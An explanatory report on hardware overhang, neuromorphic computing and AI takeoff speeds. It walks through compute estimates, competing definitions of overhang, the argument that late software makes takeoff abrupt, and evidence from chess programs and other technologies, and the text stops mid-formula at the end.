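# Hardware overhang and neuromorphic computing: how spare computing power and brain-inspired AI could affect the arrival of advanced AI

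## Background: computing power, takeoff and brain-inspired computing

A hardware overhang exists when there is already enough computing hardware to run many copies of a powerful AI at the time someone first develops its software. Some forecasters expect an overhang to make the arrival of advanced AI sudden, since developers could run the first working version on many machines at once. Neuromorphic computing applies principles from the brain to the design of software or chips. The two subjects overlap because the brain is the only working example of general intelligence, and an AI that used its methods might need much less hardware than engineers now devote to AI. Authors use the terms in both subjects inconsistently.

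### Computing power, training and inference

The usual unit of computing work in AI is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. Floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) measure how fast a chip or data centre works. A chip that sustains 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. When Tom Davidson wrote his report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, developers had already completed a training run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That run would take a single 10^15 FLOP/s chip about 95 years, so developers divide a run among thousands of chips. A run can still take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

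During training, a computer works through a huge body of data and adjusts billions of internal numbers until the program does its task well. The resulting model is stored as a file. Inference is the use of that model, and each answer takes much less computation than training did. With more chips, a trained model can produce more answers in the same time. The same chips can do both training and inference.

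Researchers therefore state training compute as a total in FLOP, and inference compute as a rate in FLOP/s or as FLOP per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Davidson separates the two because training compute affects how capable an AI is, while inference compute affects how many copies of it can run. Before AI can automate a job across the economy, it must be capable enough to do the job, and there must be enough copies to replace everyone who does it now.

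Hardware is only part of the account. Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations, a gain in what they call algorithmic efficiency. Davidson folds it into a quantity named effective compute, which for the largest training run is

effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP.

In his illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software may achieve as much as ten with 2020 software. A better algorithm thus has the same effect as a larger data centre, without any construction.

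### How software differs from a human expert

A surgeon or a chip designer takes twenty-odd years to educate, and at the end there is one of them. A trained model is a file, which anyone who holds it can copy in far less time than the training took. The copies can work on different tasks at the same time, and an operator who gives one copy more hardware can often make it run faster, up to the point where each step has to wait for the one before. The limit is the hardware at hand. For a setting in which AI does all the labour, Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the relation as

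L = C × A,

where L is the amount of AI labour, C the compute that runs it and A the efficiency with which the AI turns compute into work. Twice the chips give twice the labour, and so does an algorithm that needs half the operations.

A data centre with 100,000 of the chips described above delivers 10^20 FLOP/s. Estimates of the computing power needed to run an AI on the scale of a human brain differ widely. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) gives a range of 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. The lower figure scales up from what a computer needs to match the retina, while the upper one counts every signal at every synapse. By these estimates, the data centre could run between a thousand and a million brain-equivalents, though this crude calculation leaves out memory and the traffic between chips. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10^12 operations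 per second, so even by the lower estimate, running a single brain-equivalent would have taken nearly seventy such machines.

Chan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to present-day companies. If AI systems matched expert researchers in AI research and development and cost about as much to run as current systems, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. This estimate depends heavily on running costs. If each AI researcher cost a thousand times more to run, the millions would shrink to thousands. A million extra researchers would not bring a million times the progress, because they would duplicate one another's efforts, some problems can't be divided into parallel parts, and AI research also needs compute for experiments. Ord adds that models of this kind describe growth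 in labour rather than intelligence, since more copies can do more work without any of them being cleverer.

### Takeoff and intelligence explosion

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do nearly all the cognitive work a person can do. This definition of takeoff follows Bostrom, who, as *Redefining Fast Takeoff* explains, measures the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. In 1998 he had defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three speeds of takeoff. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

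Other authors measure takeoff from an earlier point, because AI that falls short of human level could already transform the economy. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The word "slow" is misleading, because a doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, far above anything the modern world economy has sustained. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people who say "slow" often mean "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than an abrupt one.

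Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, writing for the research group AI Impacts, scaled Christiano's test to longer periods and looked for historical growth faster than a slow takeoff. They found two apparent cases. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having doubled in any earlier 4,000-year period, and something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The estimates for those millennia are so sparse that the cases show little more than that such jumps are possible.

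Davidson measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He admits that the starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving might reach a threshold of 5 per cent, and at 50 per cent the transformation might already be under way. The median takeoff in his simulations is about three years, with a tenth of them under ten months and a tenth over twelve years. Bostrom defines takeoff as the step from AGI to superintelligence, for which Davidson's best guess is less than a year. The length of takeoff in Davidson's forecast therefore depends heavily on the definition. His model also assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and enlarging present methods, and it does not include the discovery of a new kind of algorithm, brain-inspired or otherwise.

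An intelligence explosion might take place during takeoff. In a 1965 passage that Ord quotes, the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Chan and colleagues define the term as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

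Such a loop can also fizzle out, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Chan and colleagues describe the balance after full automation with a number r, the returns to research effort. Progress slows if r is below 1, keeps its pace at 1, and accelerates for as long as r is above 1. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, but concede that these depend on limited data and simplified models. Ord points out that most such models leave out the time it takes to go once round the loop. In his analysis, growth cannot approach infinity in a finite time unless this "generation time" rapidly approaches zero. Training runs of several months are an obvious obstacle.

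A takeoff could be short even without an explosion of this kind. If the developers of the first human-level AI had access to enough chips, they could go from one copy to a million in the time it took to install the software, without any copy improving another. *Superintelligence 6* includes a version of this point among Bostrom's reasons for expecting a fast takeoff, namely that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware.

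### Two meanings of "neuromorphic"

In writing about the future of AI, "neuromorphic" usually describes software. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, imagines programmers adapting some of the brain's computational principles for computers without trying to get the biological details right, and calls the result neuromorphic AI. Electronic engineers use the word for hardware. A neuromorphic chip is a processor whose design follows the brain in some respect, for instance by sending signals as brief pulses, called spikes, or by keeping memory beside the circuits that compute. Neuromorphic AI and neuromorphic chips can each exist without the other.

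| | Ordinary chip, such as a graphics processor | Neuromorphic chip |
|---|---|---|
| **Software that borrows from the brain** | A learning rule from neuroscience, running in a conventional data centre | A model of a patch of cortex, running on spiking circuits |
| **Software that does not** | A chess program that searches through possible moves | A scheduling problem that engineers have translated into spikes |

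The distinction between the two rows is blurred. Bostrom lists, among the things already known about the brain, that it is a neural network and that it learns through reinforcement. Mainstream AI systems use both ideas and differ from the brain mostly in how they learn. Engineers train them by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error and corrects each connection according to its share in it. In 1998 Bostrom called this biologically unrealistic and described Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together, as more realistic. He also believed that backpropagation scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons, which proved wrong, since developers train today's largest models with it. Neuromorphic AI in the stricter sense also borrows more specific features of the brain, such as its learning rules or the arrangement of its parts.

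Whole brain emulation would produce a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. In Bostrom's outline, technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan the slices with an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would extract a three-dimensional map of the connections between neurons, and researchers would combine the map with models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a powerful computer. Bostrom thinks this requires very sophisticated equipment but no deep theoretical breakthrough. Neuromorphic AI needs no brain scan, but it does require an understanding of some of what brains do. A sufficiently faithful emulation would keep the memories and personality of the person it copied, whereas a neuromorphic AI would have to learn from its own experience.

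Other designs make little or no use of the brain. Bostrom describes a mathematical approach that works from first principles, which he would prefer because it forces programmers to understand what they are building. He also describes brute-force methods, such as genetic algorithms, which produce programs through repeated variation and selection. He writes that massive amounts of hardware could to some extent replace insight in brute-force methods. An overhang could therefore arise without any neuroscience.

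Brain-inspired software could come into wide use sooner than brain-inspired chips because it may be able to run on existing hardware. If researchers discovered an efficient brain-inspired algorithm that ran well on graphics processors, developers could run it in today's data centres, and the fewer operations each copy needed, the more copies those data centres could run. Manufacturers would have to make a new kind of chip in quantity before anyone could run many copies of an AI on it, however little energy it used. Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, while developers can use better software almost immediately.

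## What a hardware overhang is

Writers on AI have no agreed definition of a hardware overhang, also called a compute overhang or a computing overhang. The same situation can contain a large overhang under one definition and none under another.

### Four definitions

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses the term for a situation in which owners could divert enough existing hardware to run many powerful AI systems as soon as someone develops the software. If developers instead finish the software before the hardware to run it becomes cheap, the first powerful AI is so expensive that it stays rare.

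Four years earlier, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, described a "computing overhang" similarly. They imagined computing power continuing to double while researchers struggled to find the algorithms for general intelligence. Once the software worked, it would have an enormous stock of cheap hardware to run on, and AIs could spread across it until they outnumbered people. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a looser definition, an abundance of cheap and powerful hardware for running AI, which doesn't mention when the software arrives. It focuses on price, because cheap hardware would let more organisations afford to create a superintelligent AI.

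The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, defines a computing overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Its example, from a 2010 report by a council of advisers to the US president, is a benchmark production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

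The example isn't very good, because the improvement may not have been sudden. Spread evenly over fifteen years, a factor of 43,000 is about a doubling every year, and planners could have adopted each improvement as it appeared. For AGI, the wiki adds that the new algorithms would need only a small fraction of the hardware that is easily available, which brings its definition close to that of AI Impacts. But this can also happen without a leap in efficiency, if hardware accumulates while the software is late, as Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagined. And even an algorithm a thousand times more efficient than its predecessor won't allow many AIs to run at once if the first copy still needs all the available hardware.

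*Taboo “compute overhang”*, a post on the same forum, reports the answers its author got after asking friends what the term meant. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author considers this definition useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so a claim about hardware means little unless someone specifies the algorithms. The post offers a possible standard definition, the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, but its author would prefer that people avoid the term or define it every time.

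AI Impacts' later post *Cruxes for overhang* departs from the organisation's 2018 page and uses a meaning close to this one. In the post, an overhang exists to the extent that leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more training compute. This definition suits the post's subject, whether a legal limit on training compute would lead to a burst of progress after the limit ended.

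One reader replied to *Taboo “compute overhang”* with another meaning, which applies only once human-level AI exists. The first such AI would probably use algorithms that were far from optimal, and AI-assisted research might soon find designs that did the same work with much less compute. The reader first defined the overhang as the difference between these two amounts of compute, then corrected it to how much more intelligence a better design would get from the same training compute.

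From here on, this report uses "hardware overhang" as AI Impacts defined it in 2018, because that definition best suits the question of a sudden takeoff. Suppose a developer trains the first human-level AI on every chip it can obtain, and running one copy takes a thousandth of those chips. The developer could start running a thousand copies when training ended, which might make a takeoff abrupt. If an overhang instead meant room to enlarge the biggest training run, this example would have none, because the developer has no more chips to add.

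The 2018 definition also avoids the objection about arbitrarily good methods, because it refers to whatever software arrives first. Its weakness is the word "many", which AI Impacts does not quantify.

### Counting the copies

A simple formula makes the definition more precise:

N = fH/r

Here N is the number of copies that could run, H is the installed compute in FLOP/s, and f is the share of H that its owners could divert to the new AI within a stated time. One copy needs r FLOP/s to work at human speed.

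If H is 10^21 and f is 0.1, the new AI can use 10^20 FLOP/s. That is enough to run 100,000 copies of an AI that needs 10^15 FLOP/s, 100 copies of one that needs 10^18, or a single copy of one that needs 10^20. The table also shows the results for a smaller and a larger f. All these inputs are illustrative.

| Compute per copy (r) | f = 0.01 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10,000 copies | 100,000 copies | 500,000 copies |
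| 10^18 FLOP/s | 10 copies | 100 copies | 500 copies |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | a tenth of a copy | 1 copy | 5 copies |

Whether N copies count as "many" depends on how many people already do the same work. There is clearly an overhang with 100,000 copies and none with one, but a hundred is harder to classify. A hundred copies would be a modest addition to the thousands of researchers at a leading AI company, even though a copy running day and night would work as many hours as about four full-time employees.

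Estimates of r span several powers of ten, so estimates of N do too. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a sceptical forecast, uses a range of 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s for each AI. With 10^20 FLOP/s to divert, that gives between 100 and 10,000 copies.

The value of f depends on the time allowed, so a claim about the size of an overhang is incomplete without a time limit. A cloud company might be able to free 1 per cent of its chips in a day, 10 per cent in a month and half in a year, as customers' contracts ran out. If r were 10^18, the table's three columns would then show the same overhang at three dates, with 10 copies after a day, 100 after a month and 500 after a year.

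H is easy to overstate, because manufacturers quote the highest speed a chip can reach. *Transformative AGI by 2043* gives the maximum for Nvidia's H100, a processor for AI work, as 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That figure assumes low-precision arithmetic, calculations that divide neatly into parallel parts, no time lost waiting for data, and a chip that can skip many of the zeros in a calculation. Google achieved 58 per cent of its own chips' maximum speed when it trained its language model PaLM. An H100 that could not skip zeros would have half the quoted maximum, and at 58 per cent of that it would deliver about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, less than a third of the quoted figure. H must therefore be the speed that chips sustain in practice, and it must count the same kind of operation as r. Even then N is an upper limit, since a copy also needs enough memory to hold the model and fast enough links between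 the chips that share it.

The formula also shows how designs better than the first human-level AI would increase the number of copies. If researchers reduced r from 10^18 to 10^15 in the year after the first human-level AI, the same hardware could run 100,000 copies instead of 100. Under AI Impacts' definition, the initial overhang would be the 100 copies. The later growth would come from better software, and its speed would depend on how hard the improvements were to find.

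### Copies, speed and larger models

The quantity fH/r is really a budget, which an operator can spend in different ways. If every copy runs at s times human speed and the amount of computation per thought stays the same, then

N × s = fH/r.

Hardware that can run 100,000 copies of an AI at human speed could instead run 1,000 copies at a hundred times human speed, or in principle one copy at 100,000 times. Muehlhauser and Bostrom expected both kinds of gain, with a population of AIs larger than humanity and digital minds that might run thousands or millions of times faster than ours. The same hardware can't provide both in full, because computing power used to speed up some copies can't be used to run more of them.

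These options suit different jobs. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, *Superintelligence* treats a mind that does what a human does, only faster, as one form of superintelligence, and many minds working together as another, collective form. Ten thousand copies can check ten thousand separate legal contracts in the time one copy takes to check one. They help much less with a long proof in which each step depends on the one before. For that job, a single copy running at a hundred times human speed would do a year's thinking in under four days. Extra chips speed up a single copy only up to a point, so the trade between N and s stops well short of the extreme case. Neither option speeds up a laboratory experiment that takes a week.

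The essay series *Situational Awareness* relies mostly on running many copies of an AI. Its essay *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* forecasts that hundreds of millions of AGIs will automate AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. That forecast requires both a very large number of copies and research that divides well among them.

Extra compute can also be used to improve an AI's abilities, rather than to run it faster or run more copies of it. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) separates the speed of AI performance from its level, and notes that faster hardware often raises the level a given algorithm can attain. A developer might use the compute to train a larger model. Training takes time, whereas copies of a finished model can start at once. If the new model is three times as large and is trained on three times as much data, training takes roughly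 nine times the compute, and each copy takes about three times as much to run. Compute that could run 100,000 copies of the old model would run about 33,000 of the new one. Whether the larger model is a better use of that compute depends on whether it can do things that no number of smaller ones could manage together.

Researchers also need some of the chips for experiments, which speed up the search for better algorithms, as *Modeling Progress in AI* points out. The more chips they reserve for experiments, the fewer copies they can run.

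### Idle hardware and divertible hardware

The word "overhang" suggests a surplus of idle machines, which would be odd because chips are expensive and soon lose value as newer models come out. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* made a related objection to Bostrom's account, arguing that if hardware is cheap and helpful, and can partly replace good software, it would be surprising if an AI project weren't already using a lot of it.

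The objection is a good reason to doubt that a developer would leave its own machines idle. It has less force against AI Impacts' definition, which concerns hardware that people can divert to the new AI. A busy chip is still divertible if its owner would drop the present work for something more profitable. This is probably true of most chips in a commercial data centre. The owner would have to break or wait out contracts with customers, which takes time and money, and some work would be too important to interrupt at any likely price. These obstacles reduce f, but not to the share of chips that are idle.

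Video games created a real overhang. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics processors a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, mostly for games, and developers could easily repurpose such chips to train language models. Chip factories could also switch to new designs. The essay calls all this an overhang, along with the vast quantities of digital text available for training. It reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the start of 2022.

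Most of that growth falls outside AI Impacts' definition, because the thousandfold increase took about four years and the definition counts only hardware that already exists. In the formula, H includes the chips already in data centres and gaming computers, but not those a factory could make next year. Even the gaming computers would add little to f in the short run. Many are idle for most of the day, but they belong to millions of people and have slow home connections, which makes them hard to combine for one large model.

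Chips in a warehouse with no electricity supply are idle but not divertible, so they aren't part of H until someone connects them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this limit as C_req ≤ C_phys, meaning that developers can deploy a capability only if the available infrastructure supports the compute it requires. That infrastructure includes power, cooling, networks and buildings, which can be added only as fast as they can be built. A shortage of them prevents people from using the software but doesn't make it less capable. At the H100's maximum speed and its rated 700 watts, 10^20 FLOP/s requires 25,000 chips and 17.5 megawatts, not counting cooling.

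Suppose a developer has spent three months training a model on a cluster of 10,000 chips, and one copy of the finished model needs eight chips. On the day training ends, the cluster could run 1,250 copies. The developer may well have planned another training run for the following morning, but the cluster still counts in full because it has power, belongs to the developer, and can run the model. Its f is therefore close to 1 even within a day. An overhang can arise without any long delay in the software because training a model takes so many more chips than running one copy.

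An AI might also run only on a rare kind of machine. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) considers hardware with a particular neural network built into it, perhaps one with 10^15 or even 10^18 adjustable numbers. An operator can't copy such a model onto graphics processors as a file. If forty suitable machines exist and each can run one copy, N is at most forty, however large the world's total compute. The same limit would apply to an AI that needed neuromorphic chips.

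Programmers might avoid the restriction by writing a version for ordinary chips, but that version could need far more operations. H and r therefore each apply to a particular type of machine. A forecaster who combines the low r of a special chip with the large H of ordinary chips will wrongly conclude that there is an overhang.

### Capability overhang

AI companies now use a similar phrase, "capability overhang", for something else. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. Unlike a hardware overhang, in which the machines are ready before the software, a capability overhang involves software that already exists but that people have yet to use fully.

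OpenAI uses the term in different ways. *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026), a company post from the same month, compares what AI can do with the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs the company's programme for governments. His *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) describes the gap as one between those who take advantage of the tools and everyone else.

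The OpenAI report measures the gap by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while it works through a problem. Among subscribers to the same ChatGPT plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee uses fifteen times as many as the typical subscriber. OpenAI admits that this is an imperfect proxy, since it doesn't measure the most the tools can do. The figures only compare users with each other, and heavy users may also be far from the limit. The German technology site heise online, in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, objects that OpenAI equates heavier use of reasoning with higher productivity and would itself be the main beneficiary of increased use.

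The two kinds of overhang are connected through the demand for chips. OpenAI says that seven times the reasoning takes seven times the compute, so if typical subscribers began to use ChatGPT the way the heaviest users do, the company would need several times as much hardware. Fewer chips would then be idle, but owners could still divert chips already in use to a newer AI if its work were worth more.

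## The argument that late software makes the transition sudden

In October 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg gave a conference talk in Munich about what would happen if software, and not hardware, were holding AI back. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, start from an argument that several earlier writers had made, among them the roboticist Hans Moravec. Within a few decades, cheap computers would exceed the processing power of the human brain. Someone would then probably write the software for human-level AI within another twenty years, so human-level AI would exist before 2060. (The "singularity" of the title is the upheaval that an intelligence explosion would bring.)

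Critics usually attacked the claim about software, because owning a fast computer doesn't tell anyone how to write an intelligent program. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post from the day after the talk, considers what follows if software really is the harder problem. Human-level AI would then come later than Moravec expected, but it would also come more suddenly. The reasoning has five steps:

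1. Computing power keeps getting cheaper.
2. The software for human-level AI is harder to produce than the hardware, and extra researchers or faster computers do little to hurry it along.
3. Hardware therefore passes the level that human-level AI needs years before anyone has the software.
4. When the software arrives, its developers can at once run many copies of it, run it much faster, or run a bigger version.
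5. This extra AI labour speeds up further AI research, so takeoff is sharp.

If the software is instead easy to write, researchers would finish the first human-level AI as soon as they could afford a computer able to run it, which would probably be one of the largest in the world. They would have little hardware left over for more copies, so the supply of new chips would at first limit the speed of an intelligence explosion. People who expect the software to be hard should therefore expect a later and more abrupt takeoff than people who expect it to be easy. Sandberg finds it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

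Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon discussed the idea in 2012 as "computing overhang", a term Muehlhauser used again in his 2014 essay with Bostrom.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose that in some year $100 million buys enough hardware to run one copy of a human-level AI, but nobody has the software. If price-performance (the computing power that a dollar buys) doubles every two years and the software comes 20 years late, there are ten doublings in between. The same $100 million then runs 2^10 = 1,024 copies, at about $98,000 each. In general, a delay of D years with a doubling time of T years multiplies the number of copies by

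2^(D/T).

The result is very sensitive to the doubling time of hardware price-performance. T. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, expects price-performance to double roughly every three years at first, even after investors recognize AI's potential. At that rate, it would take a 30-year delay to reach 1,024 copies.

| Delay | Copies if price-performance doubles every 2 years | Copies if it doubles every 3 years |
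|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6 | 3 |
| 10 years | 32 | 10 |
| 20 years | 1,024 | 102 |
| 30 years | 32,768 | 1,024 |

This calculation gives the number of copies per dollar, but an overhang includes only machines that already exist. The argument therefore also depends on people having bought a great deal of hardware for other purposes, as they bought graphics processors for games.

The calculation also assumes that one copy needs no more computing power at the end of the delay than at the start. But programmers who have a thousand times more power than they expected to need have little reason to economise, and the first program that works may use much of what is available. If it needed 500 times as much as the original estimate, the number of copies would fall from 1,024 to two.

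Even a large overhang provides only a single jump. Once the new AI is running on all the hardware its owners can divert, further growth has to come from more chips or better software. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* called hardware overhangs "one-off events" and thought that AI had probably already used up its overhang.

### Why an abrupt start would matter

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that an overhang would leave people less time to respond, because the step from the first human-level AI to a very powerful one would be shorter. An overhang would also give small projects a better chance. If one copy costs $100 million, only governments and large companies can afford to try, but at $98,000 a university department could too.

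He also thinks an overhang would make it more likely that a single project came to dominate. Cheap hardware would give small projects a better chance of winning, but a short takeoff would make it less likely that more than one project won. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If takeoff lasts three years, the rival reaches human-level AI while the leader is still in the early stages, but if it lasts a week, the leader finishes before the rival begins.

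Sandberg worried that developers would have little time to make the AIs docile, and that the advantage of going first would tempt them to compromise on safety. He added that such a breakthrough would follow a long period of disappointing results, so few institutions would have prepared for it. The same reasoning applies to whole brain emulation, if neuroscience is what causes the delay.

### Is software the bottleneck?

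Shulman and Sandberg spent much of their talk on how much hardware improvements had contributed to AI progress. In many fields they found only a weak link between the two. Faster computers had brought large gains in chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often brought larger ones. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

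Sandberg's explanation is that AI research has serial bottlenecks, meaning steps that can't start until earlier ones are finished. The necessary inventions are rare, and researchers can't plan the next experiment until they have the results of the last. He thinks 10,000 people working for one year would probably not achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

The billionfold comparison is weak evidence because nobody has a scale for measuring a billionfold improvement in intelligence. Progress since 2010 has also followed a different pattern. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that over about a decade, the compute used to train language models grew by seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while better algorithms contributed a little over four. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on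 a chip, would have increased compute only about 32-fold in ten years. Nearly all the growth in training compute therefore came from developers using more chips for longer.

This is a problem for the third step of the argument. Hardware piles up unused by AI only if AI researchers can't do much with it. When larger training runs produce better models, developers buy or borrow whatever hardware they can, and the reserve shrinks. In 2023, Davidson estimated that the largest training run's share of the world's computing power could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but that by 2030 the remaining room for growth would be only a factor of 10 to 100.

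### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess is a good test of whether better software can make old hardware sufficient, because ratings measure playing strength fairly precisely. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, performed about 1.5 trillion instructions per second. Deep Junior, which drew a match with Kasparov in 2003, used about a hundredth of that. Muehlhauser and Salamon cited this in 2012 as a hundredfold gain in algorithmic efficiency in six years. The comparison is rough because Deep Blue did much of its computing on 480 chips built only for chess, and that computing is hard to convert into ordinary instructions.

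*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a LessWrong post, describes a more careful experiment with Stockfish 8, one of the strongest "classical" chess programs, which search through possible moves without a large neural network. The experiment simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish and slowed-down versions of itself, and included a series of older programs to calibrate the ratings. It imitated slower computers by reducing the number of positions Stockfish could examine in a game. It then used old benchmarks to convert these limits into millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and MIPS into the year in which a typical computer reached that speed.

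On the hardware of 2019, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength. Its rating fell below Kasparov's 2,850 only when computing speed was reduced to 68 million instructions per second (MIPS). A 100-megahertz Intel 486 processor, introduced in 1994, ran at 70 MIPS. With this software, a desktop computer could therefore have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), adds that the program would still have rated about 3,000 on a 300-megahertz Pentium II, a common computer in 1997.

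The gap between Stockfish 8 and the best programs of earlier years peaked at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. The author estimates the error in the compute figures at about 20 per cent, and certainly under 50, which is small compared with a factor of 100. A more serious weakness is that the author kept memory constant, though very old machines had much less of it.

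The gap also narrows on the slowest machines, since no algorithm can do much with almost no computation. The author suspects that future programs will never widen the gap beyond a factor of about 1,000. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, did worse than Stockfish on slow hardware. It needed a 200-megahertz Pentium to reach a rating of about 3,000, while Stockfish needed half the compute, and some old machines couldn't run a large network at all. Leela is probably the closer comparison to today's leading AI systems, since they are also neural networks.

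The experiment is good evidence that the computers of the 1990s could have done far more with better software. It is much weaker evidence for a sudden transition, because the better software arrived gradually. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found regular progress apart from one jump in 2008, worth about four years at the usual rate. Deep Blue, the first program to beat a world champion, also needed a purpose-built supercomputer, so nobody could have run a thousand copies of it soon afterwards. This fits Sandberg's description of an early, gradual arrival. Programmers in 1994 might also have been unable to find Stockfish's methods on the machines they had.

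### Have other technologies had an overhang?

Many technologies depend on one crucial input, as fast cars depend on engines. If work on such a technology paused while the input kept improving, one might expect a burst of progress when work resumed. Jeffrey Heninger looked for such bursts in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). He wanted to know whether a temporary ban on AI progress would be followed by a sudden catch-up, so he wanted cases in which something external, such as a war or a law, had caused the pause.

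Heninger examined several hundred graphs from two collections. One has 135 entries, mostly on the cost and output of products, and the other has 21 case studies of technological progress. He looked for steady growth, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. If he found that pattern, he checked what had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when war diverted industry to other work, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not get them easily until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years before stalling again, slightly short of the old trend. Even this case may not carry over to AI, because few people put money into breaking the record.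 Heninger suspects that someone would have put a jet engine in a car sooner if the record had mattered more.

He set aside two technologies whose graphs had roughly the right shape, optical cables and particle accelerators, because their pauses had technical causes. The capacity of optical cables stalled when engineers had to make three changes at once to reach the next generation, then rose quickly and returned to its trend. Progress in particle accelerators slowed whenever a design approached its limits and sped up when physicists found a new one.

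These cases are more relevant to Shulman and Sandberg's argument, though, because late software is also a pause with a technical cause. They show that a technology can stall until someone has the right idea and then catch up. But they are not clear precedents for an overhang, because Heninger attributes the recoveries to the new designs and doesn't indicate that improved inputs had accumulated before those designs arrived.

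One of his explanations for the shortage of examples also applies to late software. When a technology accounts for much of the demand for an input, that demand helps fund improvements in the input. Jet engines improved even though record-breaking cars were a negligible part of their market, but AI is a major market for graphics processors. If AI stalled for twenty years because nobody could write the software, chip companies would earn less from it and would probably invest less in the chips it needs. Hardware would then go through fewer than ten doublings during the delay.

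One reader of the study objected that AI may differ from most technologies, where the usual bottleneck is research into the technology itself. In AI the bottleneck may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The objection is reasonable if a ban causes the pause, but it doesn't help the argument from late software, whose premise is that compute is not the bottleneck.

### Algorithms that pay off more at large scale

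The argument depends on hardware and software progressing separately, so that one can get far ahead of the other. Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

To do so, they removed individual features from a small, modern Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. For most features, it needed less than twice as much. Together, all the changes they tested on small models, including the move from an older design to the Transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual gains would have given a factor of 21.7.

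They then compared designs as the models grew. The older design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a standard choice for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. To reach a lenient performance threshold, it needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach a stricter one it needed 29 times as much. Both designs improve with training compute C along curves of the form

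error = a × C^(−α),

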